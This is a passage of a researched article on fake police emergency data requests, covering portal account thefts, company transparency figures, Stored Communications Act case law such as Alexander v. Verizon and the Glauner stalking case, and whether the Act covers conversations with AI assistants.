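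Donahue replied that several of the accounts 404 Media had found were not authorized to make such requests and that Kodex had shut them down. Slashdot's *Hackers Compromise Accounts of Kodex* (2023), which reprinted part of the report, noted that there was no evidence that hackers had used a stolen account to get data from a technology company. If Donahue was right, the separate permission for emergency requests blocked the hackers even though the login had not. But his reply covered only accounts that journalists had found, and there may have been others.

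Two months later, someone on a criminal forum offered access to the Kodex portal used by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. CoinDesk (2023) reported that Kodex called the offer a "scam". The security firm Hudson Rock had found that malware had infected the computers of three police officers, in Taiwan, Uganda and the Philippines. Both claims could be true, because a thief may have a real officer's password and still be unable to get a request answered.

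Stolen police logins are in circulation. InfoStealers' *Infostealer Infections Lead to Hacking of Google, TikTok, and Meta* reported that Hudson Rock had found more than 50 sets of login details for Google's law enforcement portal, taken by malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Criminals were advertising access to the portals of Google, Meta and TikTok at the time. Hudson Rock sells protection against this kind of theft, and its count does not show how many of the passwords still worked.

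In September 2025 criminals opened their own account in Google's Law Enforcement Request System (LERS). A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which claims members from three older hacking groups including LAPSUS$, posted a screenshot of what looked like Google's automatic welcome message. Google confirmed that the account was fraudulent and said it had been disabled. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Google's statement that nobody had made any requests with the account and that "no data was accessed". The group also claimed to have accessed an FBI background check system, but the FBI declined to comment.

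Google did not explain how the account got past its approval process. The incident appears to have caused no harm, but it is still troubling because Google's portal is supposed to admit only people Google has approved. The criminals never sent a request, so nobody learned whether Google's reviewers would have spotted a fake one.

On October 1, 2025, criminals sent a registrar (a company that manages web addresses) a fraudulent legal order to seize Kodex's domain. The registrar froze the domain, and Kodex's website, portal, software connections to clients and some email services were down for almost four hours. In *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025), Kodex said that ownership of the domain never changed, that the attackers got no customer data and that nobody had breached Kodex itself.

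Kodex did not name the registrar, but Briefly's *Kodex outage blamed on AWS social engineering attack*, which summarizes a report in The Register, identifies it as Amazon Web Services. Amazon said it had corrected the error quickly after learning of it and was taking steps to prevent another. The attackers had apparently tried to move the domain to a different registrar. If they had succeeded, they might have been able to intercept email and take over accounts.

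This was a forged legal order rather than a fake emergency request, and the registrar was not a Kodex client. But the incident showed a drawback of concentrating requests in one place. For those four hours, any officer who depended on the portal had to find another way to reach the companies that use it, and Kodex's statement does not mention what happened to emergencies in progress. A company that uses a portal therefore needs a fallback for emergencies, with checks as strict as the portal's.

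The offers continued in 2026. On February 17, Dataminr found a forum post selling a Kodex law enforcement account, and nine days later the same seller was offering hacked American police mailboxes and forged police identification. The seller wanted twice as much for the Kodex account as for a mailbox. That may mean criminals find portal accounts harder to obtain, but it may equally be a guess at what buyers will pay. Miller-Osborn advised companies to review active Kodex accounts for unusual logins or volumes of requests.

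An advertised account may not work. Kodex had written seven months earlier that fraudsters occasionally try to cheat one another by selling Kodex accounts it has already blocked. The company has an interest in this explanation, but buyers on criminal forums do get cheated, and there is still no public case of someone using a stolen Kodex account to obtain a customer's data. The companies known to have released data received the requests by email or through channels that nobody has identified. The evidence therefore favours portals over email, but it is weaker than it looks because a successful fraud through a portal would probably stay hidden too.

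### What the companies' figures show

Several companies publish counts of emergency requests. The Apple and Verizon figures in the table come from their transparency reports. The worldwide Meta figures come from Voronoi, a data graphics site, which took them from Meta's report. KrebsOnSecurity collected the older figures for AT&T and Snap.

| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Company's response |
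|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon (US) | January–June 2026 | 35,001 | No separate rate; released nothing for about 6% of demands of all kinds |
| Apple (worldwide) | July–December 2025 | 3,343 | Gave data for 79% |
| Meta (worldwide) | January–June 2025 | About 46,000 | No separate rate; gave data for about 79% of requests of all kinds |
| AT&T | July–December 2021 | Nearly 19,000 | Gave some data for about 95% |
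| Snap (US requests) | July–December 2021 | 2,085 | Gave data for 59% |
| Snap (other countries) | July–December 2021 | 1,448 | Gave data for 64% |

AT&T's approval rate is much higher than Snap's. The companies don't explain why, but a phone company can usually find some data for a working number, while a social network may have no account that matches the request. A low approval rate is therefore weak evidence of careful checking.

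In the second half of 2023, Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests. It provided records in response to about 90 percent of all demands, including subpoenas and warrants, but people often quote that figure as its approval rate for emergency requests alone. A 2022 KrebsOnSecurity article applied a similar figure, 91 percent, to emergency requests in one passage and to all requests in another.

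Verizon's report for early 2026 can be used to estimate how many emergency requests it refused. The company released nothing in response to about 7 percent of its 93,805 subpoenas and about 14 percent of its 34,766 warrants and general orders. Those refusals and empty searches total roughly 11,400, which is already slightly more than 6 percent of the 173,827 demands of every kind, so Verizon must have refused very few emergency requests. Even allowing for rounding, it could have left only about 500 of the 35,001 emergency requests unanswered, or less than 2 percent.

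That figure is surprisingly low. Officers in a hurry must sometimes ask about a number that belongs to another phone company, and Verizon lists this as a common reason for having nothing to release. Verizon may not count such requests when they are emergencies. But if the estimate is close, emergency requests, which no judge has approved, succeed at Verizon more often than warrants do. This may be partly because reviewers can find more faults in a warrant, such as the wrong type of order for the data.

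Verizon has received between about 32,600 and 36,700 emergency requests in every half-year since late 2021, while the subpoenas it receives have risen by about two-thirds and the warrants have more than doubled. Police do not seem to be replacing warrants with emergency requests on a large scale. The totals are of little use for detecting fakes, because they change by one or two thousand from one period to the next, enough to hide several hundred fakes.

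Apple's report is more informative because it separates refusals from requests that produced nothing for other reasons. Of the 3,343 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, Apple gave data for 2,652. It rejected or challenged 258, about 8 percent, and supplied no data for another 433, for example because it held nothing relevant. Apple may reject a request because it is unclear or inappropriate, or because the officer failed to show there was an emergency, and the report does not count requests from impostors separately.

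Apple rejected or challenged about 10 percent of the 1,143 American emergency requests but fewer than 2 percent of the 1,009 British ones. Britain has far fewer police forces than the United States, so Apple's reviewers may know the people who send the requests. India sent only 17 requests, and Apple turned down 13.

Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020, and it supplied data for 93 percent of the requests it received that year. The number of requests has since almost tripled, and the rate has fallen to 79 percent. Stricter checking after the embarrassing incidents of 2021 and 2022 could explain the lower rate, but so could more officers asking for data that Apple doesn't have. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

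Meta's emergency requests more than doubled between early 2021 and early 2025, when its reviewers were receiving roughly 250 a day. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), emergencies made up 6 percent of the 81,064 requests from the United States, or about 4,900. If Voronoi's worldwide figure is right, around nine in ten emergency requests come from other countries, where a callback may involve another language and an agency the reviewer has never heard of. Meta postponed its figures for late 2025 until the second half of 2026 because it had changed its reporting schedule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

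Google and Microsoft are harder to compare because neither gave a separate count of emergency requests when KrebsOnSecurity looked in 2022, and Google did not respond when asked for one. Kieran Maynard's *Google User Data Requests*, an unofficial compilation, breaks down Google's figures by country and type of legal process through 2025. Microsoft reports receiving 27,412 law enforcement requests for consumer data in the second half of 2025 and rejecting about 21 percent of them. Those figures cover requests of all kinds, so they do not show how often Microsoft rejects emergency requests.

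### Failed checks and undetected fakes

The only published figures on how often emergency requests fail an identity check come from Kodex. It told KrebsOnSecurity in November 2024 that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had processed in the previous 12 months, about 30 percent, had failed "second-level verification". Over the same period it suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users, 460 of them American.

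The three in ten emergency requests that failed a check were not necessarily fake. An agency may not confirm a request in time, or an officer may lack the right permission. Kodex did not define second-level verification or say how many of the 485 came from impostors. The accounts it suspended don't all belong to impostors either. Kodex has described finding officers whose passwords had leaked from another service, and agencies whose entire email system was compromised. Suspending such accounts is sensible, but many of them belong to real officers whose only mistake was reusing a password.

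The figure could also be too low. Some of the 1,112 requests that passed may have come from an impostor with a convincing account, or from an officer who invented the danger.

Kodex's rate also can't be applied to other companies. It would imply more than 10,000 fake emergency requests to Verizon in six months, and there is no evidence of that. Kodex handled only 1,597 requests in a year, while Verizon received 35,000 in half a year. Kodex's clients also included a growing number of banks and cryptocurrency platforms, which attract thieves and presumably get fewer requests about missing children. Donahue said in 2022 that emergencies made up less than 3 percent of the requests sent through Kodex, compared with 5 to 30 percent elsewhere, depending on the industry.

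Kodex has since reported a rise in fake emergency requests and repeated use of hacked police email systems to get into companies' portals (*Q1 2025 Law Enforcement Threat Intelligence Report*, 2025). The report's summary of findings includes no count, and Kodex sells protection against fraud, so it has a commercial reason to report more of it.

In 2022, KrebsOnSecurity could find no figures for how many fake requests each company had received, let alone how many it had honoured, and the latest reports from Apple and Verizon contain no such count. Companies have little incentive to publish the number they honoured, since it would embarrass them and might encourage lawsuits. They also could not produce a reliable count, because they file the requests that fooled them with the genuine ones. In Apple's table, a successful fake would be counted among the 2,652 requests for which Apple provided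 data, slightly raising the approval rate.

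## What does US law allow, and who is liable when the emergency is false?

A customer may want to sue a company that gave her address to a criminal. Her most obvious federal claim is under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which forbids companies to disclose customers' data but protects those that disclose it in good faith. Courts worked out what good faith means in cases about real police officers, and how that protection applies when the officer is an impostor is much less certain.

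### The ban and the exceptions

Section 2702(a) of the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* bars a company that provides a messaging service or data storage to the public from knowingly giving the content of customers' communications to any person or entity. (It is less clear whether companies that run AI assistants fit either description.) For non-content customer records, the ban covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", and section 2702(c)(6) confirms that a company may give them to anyone else. This narrower rule guards against police who ask a company for records instead of going to court, but it does little to stop people who impersonate police.

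The Act lists nine exceptions for content and seven for records, such as disclosure with the customer's consent or to protect the company's own rights and property. The emergency exception is in both lists, at section 2702(b)(8) for content and section 2702(c)(4) for records. Both versions require the company to believe in good faith that the danger exists, and both cover only data related to the emergency. A company that hands over ten years of messages to help find someone who went missing yesterday may be disclosing more than the exception allows.

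Under section 2707(a), a customer can sue over a wrongful disclosure if the company acted knowingly or intentionally. Section 2703(e) gives the company immunity if it provided data "in accordance with the terms of" a court order, warrant, subpoena or statutory authorization, and the emergency exception is a statutory authorization. Section 2707(e) gives it a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a warrant, a court order, a grand jury subpoena or a statutory authorization. On the wording of these sections, a company whose disclosure was not authorized would lose the immunity but could still use the defence if it had good reason to think the disclosure was authorized. The defence also defeats claims under any other law, such as state-law negligence.

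### How Congress loosened the wording

The 1986 Act let a company give police messages that it had come across by accident and that seemed to concern a crime, but it had no exception for emergencies involving danger to life. Congress added one in the USA PATRIOT Act, about six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and rewrote it twice in the next five years. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* preserve the earlier wording.

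| Year | What the company had to believe before disclosing content | What it had to believe before disclosing records |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Reasonably, that an immediate danger required disclosure without delay | Reasonably, that an immediate danger justified disclosure |
| 2002 | In good faith, that a danger required disclosure without delay | No change |
| 2006 | No change | In good faith, that a danger required disclosure without delay |

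The Homeland Security Act of 2002 made the content exception easier to use by requiring only a good-faith belief instead of a reasonable one and dropping the word "immediate". It also expanded who could receive messages in an emergency to any federal, state or local governmental entity, not just law enforcement agencies. The Act added "statutory authorization" to the immunity in section 2703(e), which extended that immunity to companies that disclose data voluntarily.

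For about three years, the law was therefore stricter in some respects about disclosing a customer's name than about disclosing her messages. Congress ended the mismatch in 2006 by relaxing the rule for records. Tightening the rule for content would have made more sense, because messages usually reveal far more than a name.

The 2006 law also requires the Attorney General to tell the judiciary committees of both houses of Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received content from under the emergency exception. The report must also summarize why companies disclosed the content in investigations that closed without criminal charges. Since 2015 it has also had to count the accounts from which the department received records. This is a sensible check on federal agents who exaggerate emergencies, but it does not cover state and local police. It also misses disclosures to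 impostors, because the Justice Department never receives that data.

### The Louisiana arson case

The Act does not define good faith. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.* (2017), Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod defined it for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

At about 6:30 one morning in August 2014, a fire broke out at a couple's home in West Monroe, Louisiana. The couple put it out, called the police more than two hours later and named a former employee, Matthew Alexander, as the likely arsonist. At 3 p.m. a detective phoned Verizon. He said the fire had happened that morning and that he wanted to know where the suspect's phone had been that day, not where it was now. The Verizon employee replied that the situation met the company's guidelines and faxed him a form. The detective certified on the form that the request involved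 a danger of death or serious injury, and wrote that there had been victims inside the house.

By about 4:15 p.m. Verizon had sent the detective the subscriber's identity, the phone's location data and details of calls and text messages, starting three days before the fire. It did not send the content of any message. Police arrested Alexander, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and two counts of attempted second-degree murder. A state judge then excluded the phone records from evidence, finding no urgent circumstances that excused the detective from getting a warrant. Alexander sued Verizon for $5 million without a lawyer.

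The state judge's ruling did not help Alexander, because his lawsuit was about how Verizon had behaved. The Fifth Circuit asked whether the company's conduct was objectively reasonable, meaning whether a sensible company could have done the same, whatever the employee privately thought. It found that Verizon could reasonably rely on a signed certification that described an arson with people in the house and gave the detective's badge number and title, and that the company "was not required to verify" its contents. The court dismissed the case without a trial.

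Judge Elrod drew the objective test partly from the rules that protect police officers from lawsuits and partly from earlier appeals court decisions. She also reasoned that fear of lawsuits might make companies unwilling to help in an emergency.

The ruling is weakest on the phone call. Verizon knew that the fire was more than eight hours old and that the detective did not want the suspect's current location, so it is hard to see why he needed the records immediately. One possible answer is that someone who had tried to kill two people was still at large, and the records could show whether police had the right man. Elrod cited a similar Georgia case, in which the suspect in a double homicide was still free. But she put the most weight on the possibility that the situation could have changed between the call and the form, even though the form described the same fire and the whole exchange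 with Verizon took little more than an hour.

The appeals court did not consider whether the exception violated the Fourth Amendment, because Alexander first raised that argument on appeal. The case also did not involve content. The exception for content uses the same good-faith wording, so judges would probably apply the same test. They might still expect more care from a company releasing someone's private messages, because what counts as reasonable usually depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

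### Other courts' tests

The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many large technology companies are based. In *Sams v. Yahoo* (2013), it considered a customer's complaint that Yahoo had disclosed account details in response to a subpoena. The court held that the good-faith defence protects a company if the document appears valid on its face and nothing irregular about it should have put the company on notice. This part of the test is objective. The test also has a subjective part, under which a company loses the defence if it actually knew the document was invalid.

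Elrod rejected the subjective part, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had borrowed it from an old rule for lawsuits against police officers that the Supreme Court has abandoned. She added that Verizon would also have won under a combined test. The difference should rarely matter, because a company that knows a request is fake can seldom show that it acted reasonably in granting it.

The objective part of the *Sams* test is more useful for fake requests, even though the court was writing about subpoenas. An emergency data request has no court document to check, but it can still have irregularities, such as a private email address or a department that does not exist. A company that overlooks them would have trouble arguing that it had no warning.

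In an older case, *Freedman v. America Online*, police in Connecticut sent AOL a warrant form that no judge had signed, and AOL gave them a subscriber's details. A federal court in Connecticut held that the police had themselves violated the Act by obtaining the records this way. In 2004 a federal court in Virginia, ruling on the claims against AOL, held that the good-faith defence requires both an honest belief that the disclosure was legal and reasonable grounds for that belief, which is a demanding standard for a company that missed the lack of a signature.

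AOL also argued that it had responded to an emergency, and the Virginia court considered that argument in a separate ruling. Because AOL disclosed records, and did so before 2006, the old wording applied, and AOL needed a reasonable belief in an immediate danger. The Fifth Circuit's test restores much of the reasonableness requirement that Congress removed, but it does not require the danger to be immediate. A company today can therefore justify an emergency disclosure somewhat more easily than AOL could.

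### When the officer is an impostor

The people who asked for data in *Alexander* and *Freedman* were real police officers. An impostor raises a new problem, because the emergency exception permits disclosure only to a "governmental entity". Section 2711 of the Act defines this as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision of a state, such as a county or city. An impostor with a stolen police password does not meet this definition.

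Foreign police are not a governmental entity either. In 2006 Congress deleted the words "Federal, State, or local" before "governmental entity" in the content exception, but this did not extend the exception to foreign governments. The same law added a definition of the term, which made the deleted words unnecessary.

As a result, an American company may give a British detective a customer's name and address, because the law bans disclosing records only to American authorities. The emergency exception does not let the company give the detective the customer's messages, however serious the danger. Since 2018 a separate exception has allowed companies to answer orders from countries that have a suitable agreement with the United States, but it does not cover informal emergency requests. If a life depended on the messages, the company's safest course would probably be to give them to the FBI,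 which could pass them on.

The definition has an odd consequence for the usual kind of fraud, in which an impostor obtains a name, address and phone number. The SCA forbids a company to give records to the government but lets it give them to anyone else, including an impostor. On the plain wording, then, a company that gives a customer's address to a fake sheriff's deputy has not violated the SCA, although it would need an exception to give the same address to a real one.

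A judge might resist this result because the company would benefit from its own mistake in believing it was dealing with the government. But section 2702(a)(3) concerns who receives the records, and a judge would have to stretch it to cover a company's mistaken belief. The customer would do better to rely on another law, for example by suing for negligence. A phone customer could also invoke the Telecommunications Act, which requires phone companies to protect call records.

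The ban on disclosing content, by contrast, covers disclosure to anyone. A company that gives a customer's messages to an impostor violates the Act unless an exception applies, and the emergency exception does not apply because no governmental entity received the data. Whether the company must pay damages then depends on the good-faith provisions, which are ambiguous.

The customer can argue that the exception's good-faith standard covers only the company's belief about the emergency, not its belief about who is asking. The recipient must actually be a governmental entity, and here it was not. The company therefore did not act "in accordance with the terms of" a statutory authorization, as the immunity requires. She can add that the company can hardly have relied on an authorization that never covered the disclosure.

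The company's best reply is that the good-faith defence would add little to the immunity if it protected only disclosures that really were authorized. A defence based on reliance is most useful to someone who turns out to have been wrong, like an officer who carries out a warrant that a court later finds invalid. Judges also try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect, and Elrod relied on that principle elsewhere in *Alexander*. The principle does not settle the matter, because even on the narrower reading the defence would still be available to police officers and apply to claims under other laws. Still, the company seems to have the better argument on the defence and the customer on the immunity.

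The case would then depend on whether the company reasonably believed the impostor. *Alexander* helps companies less than it first appears to. The Fifth Circuit thought the detective's badge number and title made it reasonable to rely on his form, but the court had no reason to ask whether he was a detective at all. An impostor can easily supply such details, and the group that deceived Charter used the names of real Jacksonville officers. A reasonable company is also expected to learn from experience, and since the FBI's 2024 warning, any large company would find it difficult to say that it had never considered that a request might be fake.

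Discord would have a fairly strong defence for the disclosure it made in 2022, because the request came from a genuine police account and few people outside the industry knew about this kind of fraud. A company that answered a request from a private email address today would have a much weaker defence.

### What a company has to know

Before the good-faith defence comes up, the customer has to show that the company acted with a "knowing or intentional" state of mind. Appeals courts disagree about what the company must have known, and a lawsuit over a fake request could depend on the answer.

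The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, took the stricter view in *Long v. Insight Commc'ns of Cent. Ohio, LLC* (2015). According to Justia's summary, investigators looking for someone who was sharing child sexual abuse images subpoenaed an internet provider to identify the subscriber behind a particular internet address. The provider named a family whose internet address differed by one digit. Agents searched the family's home, in full view of the neighbours according to the family, before they discovered the error.

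The family lost its case against the provider. As Elrod explains the ruling, the Sixth Circuit required proof that the provider knew it was disclosing information and also knew the facts that made the disclosure unauthorized. The provider knew it was naming a subscriber but did not know it was the wrong one.

A customer whose data went to an impostor would almost always fail this test, because the fraud works only if the company doesn't know the requester is an impostor. The company could win even if it had ignored obvious warning signs, since carelessness doesn't count as knowledge. The customer's claim would fail before a court considered whether the company had behaved reasonably.

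The Fifth Circuit rejected this reading in *Alexander*. Verizon had argued that a customer must show the company knew it was violating the Act. Elrod, following the Virginia court in *Freedman*, answered that this would make the good-faith defence pointless, because a company that knew it had no authorization could never claim good faith, and a company that did not know would never need the defence. In the Fifth Circuit, a company acts knowingly if it is aware of the facts that make up the offence, such as giving a customer's records to a government agency, and intentionally if the disclosure was not an accident.

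Elrod's reading is the more convincing account of how the provisions fit together. It also makes the dispute about whether the company took reasonable care, which is the right question. The facts of Long may explain why the Sixth Circuit preferred the other reading, since a clerk's one-digit mistake is closer to an accident than to a decision. But a company that grants a fake emergency request has decided to release the data, and it should have to explain why.

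### The stalker who deceived Verizon

The best-documented lawsuit by a victim of police impersonation, against Verizon, shows how hard it can be to get an answer to any of these questions.

In the summer of 2023, Robert Glauner of New Mexico met a North Carolina woman on an adult website. She gave him her phone number and an alias, then blocked him when the conversations made her uncomfortable. He kept contacting her from other numbers, so she followed police advice and changed her own at a Verizon store, where she mentioned the harassment. Her lawyer told Hanrahan and Donovan that the change brought "about 10 days of peace" (*Knife, rope and the intent to kill*).

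Glauner then wrote to the Verizon team that handles police requests, posing as a homicide detective in the town of Cary. He attached a forged search warrant and asked for the woman's full name and new number. He also phoned to hurry the company, claiming that the suspect was about to flee. On October 5 Verizon sent him her records, including her name and address. According to the lawsuit, he called again a few days later because he could not understand the records, and an employee explained them to him.

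The private Proton Mail address was one of several warning signs. The warrant had the wrong format and lacked an additional form that North Carolina requires, according to a passage of the criminal complaint reproduced by Gruber (2023). Law & Crime's *Pick me up a f—ing rifle* describes the woman's allegation that the judge whose signature appeared on the warrant sat in a different county from the one it named. When investigators showed the judge the document, she said she had not signed it.

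Glauner later impersonated a second officer and sent another forged warrant, this time for text messages, pictures and location data. It is unclear whether he received any of these. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman* reports that Verizon accepted the warrants and provided the information he requested, but news reports on the lawsuit mention only that he obtained the woman's name, address, new number and call logs.

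The call logs were damaging because they led him to the people around her. He called her mother and her workplace and sent her friends and family messages that included threats of rape. He also asked the police to check on her at home. In 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker*, she said he had harassed her daughter's therapist too. In early November he drove to North Carolina, threatening on the way to kill her. She had already left the house, and he had a knife and rope with him when police watching it arrested him nearby on November 6.

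Glauner pleaded guilty in January 2025 to stalking, sending a threat, and three counts each of aggravated identity theft and fraud to obtain confidential phone records. A federal judge sentenced him that April to 65 months in prison, more than twice the sentence of either of the two ViLE members.

A Verizon representative had told the woman in a text message that the impostor "also victimized us". Verizon was a victim under criminal law, since Glauner admitted defrauding it. But the company could have called the Cary police and learned that they had no such detective, whereas the woman had no way to stop the disclosure.

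In August 2024 she sued Verizon in federal court under the initials M.D., accusing it of violating the SCA, acting negligently, and intentionally or recklessly causing her emotional distress. She asked for at least $75,000. Her SCA claim faced the obstacle described above, because her name, address and call logs were records and Glauner was not the government. The claim would have been much stronger if Verizon had also sent him her text messages.

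The negligence claim did not depend on that distinction, but Verizon could have answered it with the good-faith defence, which covers claims under any law. Verizon would then have been in the awkward position of arguing that Glauner was not a police officer, to defeat the SCA claim, and that it had reasonably thought he was, to defeat the negligence claim. Companies may make alternative arguments like these, but the second would have been hard to win under the *Sams* test, given the private email address, the defective warrant and the judge from the wrong county.

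According to Law360's *M.D. v. Verizon Communications, Inc. et al*, a federal court sent the case to arbitration in September 2025, before any judge had decided the point. A federal law lets people with sexual harassment claims stay out of arbitration, but the court held that it did not apply to her claims against Verizon. Arbitrators usually decide cases in private, so the public may never learn whether she received anything.

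### Forged warrants and fake emergencies

Glauner invented an urgent situation, but he sent Verizon a forged warrant, and the law treats forged warrants differently from fake emergency requests. News reports often describe his fraud as a fake emergency request. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop*, which broke the story, linked it to both fake emergency requests and fake warrants.

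A company that obeys a convincing forged warrant can say it thought it had to comply, but a company that grants a fake emergency request was free to refuse. One might therefore expect the law to be harsher on companies that fall for fake emergencies than on those that obey forged warrants.

The standard for emergency requests is probably more lenient in practice than the one for warrants. Under *Sams*, a company is expected to notice obvious defects in a warrant, but *Alexander* allows it to accept an officer's account of an emergency without checking. A request that comes with little evidence also gives a careful reviewer fewer defects to notice.

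A company in a hurry may also confuse a warrant with an emergency request. Glauner sent a warrant, which ordinarily allows time for checking, but added a story that called for speed. A company that believes such a story may check the warrant less carefully than it should. If it doubts the warrant, it can treat the request as an emergency only if the situation meets the legal standard, a danger of death or serious injury. The possibility that a suspect will leave the state does not meet that standard on its own.

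### What a company risks

Because the emergency exception is optional, a company that refuses a request faces little risk under federal law. But Kansas and some other states require phone companies to give police a phone's location in certain emergencies. These laws are named after Kelsey Smith, a teenager who was kidnapped and murdered in 2007. Her phone company took days to release the location data that led searchers to her body.

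A customer can in theory sue a company that discloses her data to an impostor. Under section 2707, if she wins, she can recover her losses and any profit the company made from the violation, with a minimum award of $1,000, and the court may add punitive damages if the violation was wilful or intentional. But at least two federal appeals courts have held that a customer must prove some actual loss to get the $1,000. She has two years to sue from the time she could reasonably have discovered the violation, which helps the many victims who find out late.

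Most victims would not get that far, even if they found out how the criminal had located them. The SCA may not cover what the company released, and if it does, the company can claim good faith. The victim's contract with the company may also rule out a court case. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York sent another customer's claims against Verizon, about the alleged sale of her data, to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Customer Fails to Avoid Arbitration Over Data Dispute* (2025) quotes the judge calling it "unfortunate" that so many disputes between unequal parties go to arbitration.

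The sums are also small for a large company. M.D. asked for at least $75,000. Verizon would need at least two full-time employees to call back every agency that sends it an emergency request, and they would probably cost more than that in a year. A company that cared only about its legal bills would therefore have little reason to make the calls. But companies also care about their reputations and don't want to help a stalker, and many do more checking than the case law requires.

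*Alexander* contributes to this imbalance. Judge Elrod wanted to avoid discouraging companies from helping in emergencies, and Verizon argued that the Act does not expect its staff to question officers' assessments of an emergency. It makes sense not to expect a phone company's employee to second-guess a detective about how dangerous an arsonist is. But the employee can check whether the caller is a detective without judging the danger. A court could accept everything *Alexander* held about the emergency and still find it unreasonable to release data without confirming who had asked for it. Judges will have few opportunities to rule this way while customers' contracts keep sending these disputes to arbitration.

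## Do these laws cover conversations with AI assistants?

A phone company or an email service clearly falls under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). A company that runs an AI assistant probably does too, but Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), an article for litigators, found no reported decision directly on point. SCA coverage determines whether federal law restricts the release of a conversation log and whether a company that releases one to an impostor has a federal defence.

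### Two kinds of provider from 1986

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. In the 1980s, this could be a firm that processed other businesses' payrolls on its mainframe.

One company can be both kinds of service. Colorado Lawyer describes *Crispin v. Christian Audigier, Inc.*, in which a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as computing services for opened ones.

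A chatbot is an unusual communication service because the company's own software writes the replies, rather than carrying messages between people as an email service does. The ban on disclosure by communication services also protects content only in "electronic storage", which means either brief storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A saved conversation has already been delivered, and the user often has no other copy for it to back up. However, according to Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits interpret backup broadly, including data that the provider keeps so that the user can return to it.

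The definition of a computing service fits better. According to Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, a law firm's copy of the statute, the ban covers material that a customer sends electronically and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. That phrase fairly describes an assistant's reply, although Congress was not thinking of chatbots. But the ban applies only if the company holds the content "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer, and the main argument against coverage relies on that word.

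### The case for coverage

In March 2026, Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years, argued that a prompt counts as the content of a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". They base this on the Act's legislative history. They also conclude that AI companies are, at a minimum, remote computing services.

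The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that someone who visits a website is also exchanging data with a computer. Courts have readily treated those exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have disagreed more about what counts as content, but search queries and text typed into online forms have qualified.

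The website cases are better evidence that a prompt is an electronic communication than that an AI company is a provider under the Act, because a website can receive electronic communications without being a provider. In 2005, a federal court in Brooklyn held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider, although customers sent it their details through its website. Passengers had sued because JetBlue gave their data to a data-mining company. An AI company has a weaker argument that it is not a provider, because it sells the processing of customers' text, whereas JetBlue sold flights and used its website to take bookings.

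The federal government has also acted as though the SCA applies. In 2025 an agent of Homeland Security Investigations in Portland, Maine, obtained a warrant for the OpenAI account of a user who had entered particular prompts. The agent's affidavit based the court's jurisdiction on the SCA. It cited the sections on content held by communication services and by computing services, without specifying which one applied. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession that the SCA covers AI companies, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

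Even if the wording was copied, an agent in Maine who wanted data from a company in California had good reason to rely on the SCA. An ordinary federal search warrant generally reaches only property in the judge's own district, while a warrant under the SCA can reach a provider anywhere in the country. But the agent's reliance on the Act is much weaker evidence that it covers OpenAI than a judge's ruling after hearing both sides would be.

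The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. That warrant is sealed, so the public can't tell whether the FBI relied on the SCA. It is weaker evidence than the OpenAI warrant because the FBI might have sought a warrant for constitutional reasons alone.

Most specialists who have addressed the question think the laws probably cover these conversations. Brookings' *It's Time for Congress to Update a 40-Year-Old Surveillance Law* lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon among the companies that the 1986 law governs. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports that panelists at a 2026 conference of privacy professionals agreed that many chatbots probably fit both definitions, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are so technical and dated.

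In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) also ask Congress to redefine "processing services" to suit modern technology. The request suggests that they are not fully confident in the present definition. A Senate bill to update the Act's privacy protections went to the Judiciary Committee on June 1, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *S 4649*, 2026).

### The California theory

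The most serious threat to coverage comes from a murder case that doesn't involve AI. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with killing his brother Samuel. Pina's lawyers wanted to argue self-defence, so they subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's messages, hoping to show that he was violent. The companies replied that the SCA forbade disclosure. Prosecutors could have obtained the messages with a warrant but did not ask for one, and the Act gives the defence no equivalent way to get them.

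In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta were outside the Act's limits on disclosure because they can access and use customers' content for their own business purposes. California's highest court had raised this question in 2020 and left it open. The appeal court applied the theory to each kind of provider:

- For a communication service, it reasoned that content the company also keeps for profit is not in "electronic storage", even if the company keeps it as a backup too.
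- For a computing service, it reasoned that such a company does not hold the content "solely" to provide storage or processing.

In their 2024 article, Pell and Salgado answered that nothing in the definition of electronic storage makes backup the only permitted purpose. They also argued that scanning for malware, showing advertisements and improving a product are all part of running the service. Almost everything a business does is partly for profit, so on the court's theory hardly any commercial provider would be covered. This argument is persuasive because Congress wrote the Act for private companies and hoped it would help their market grow.

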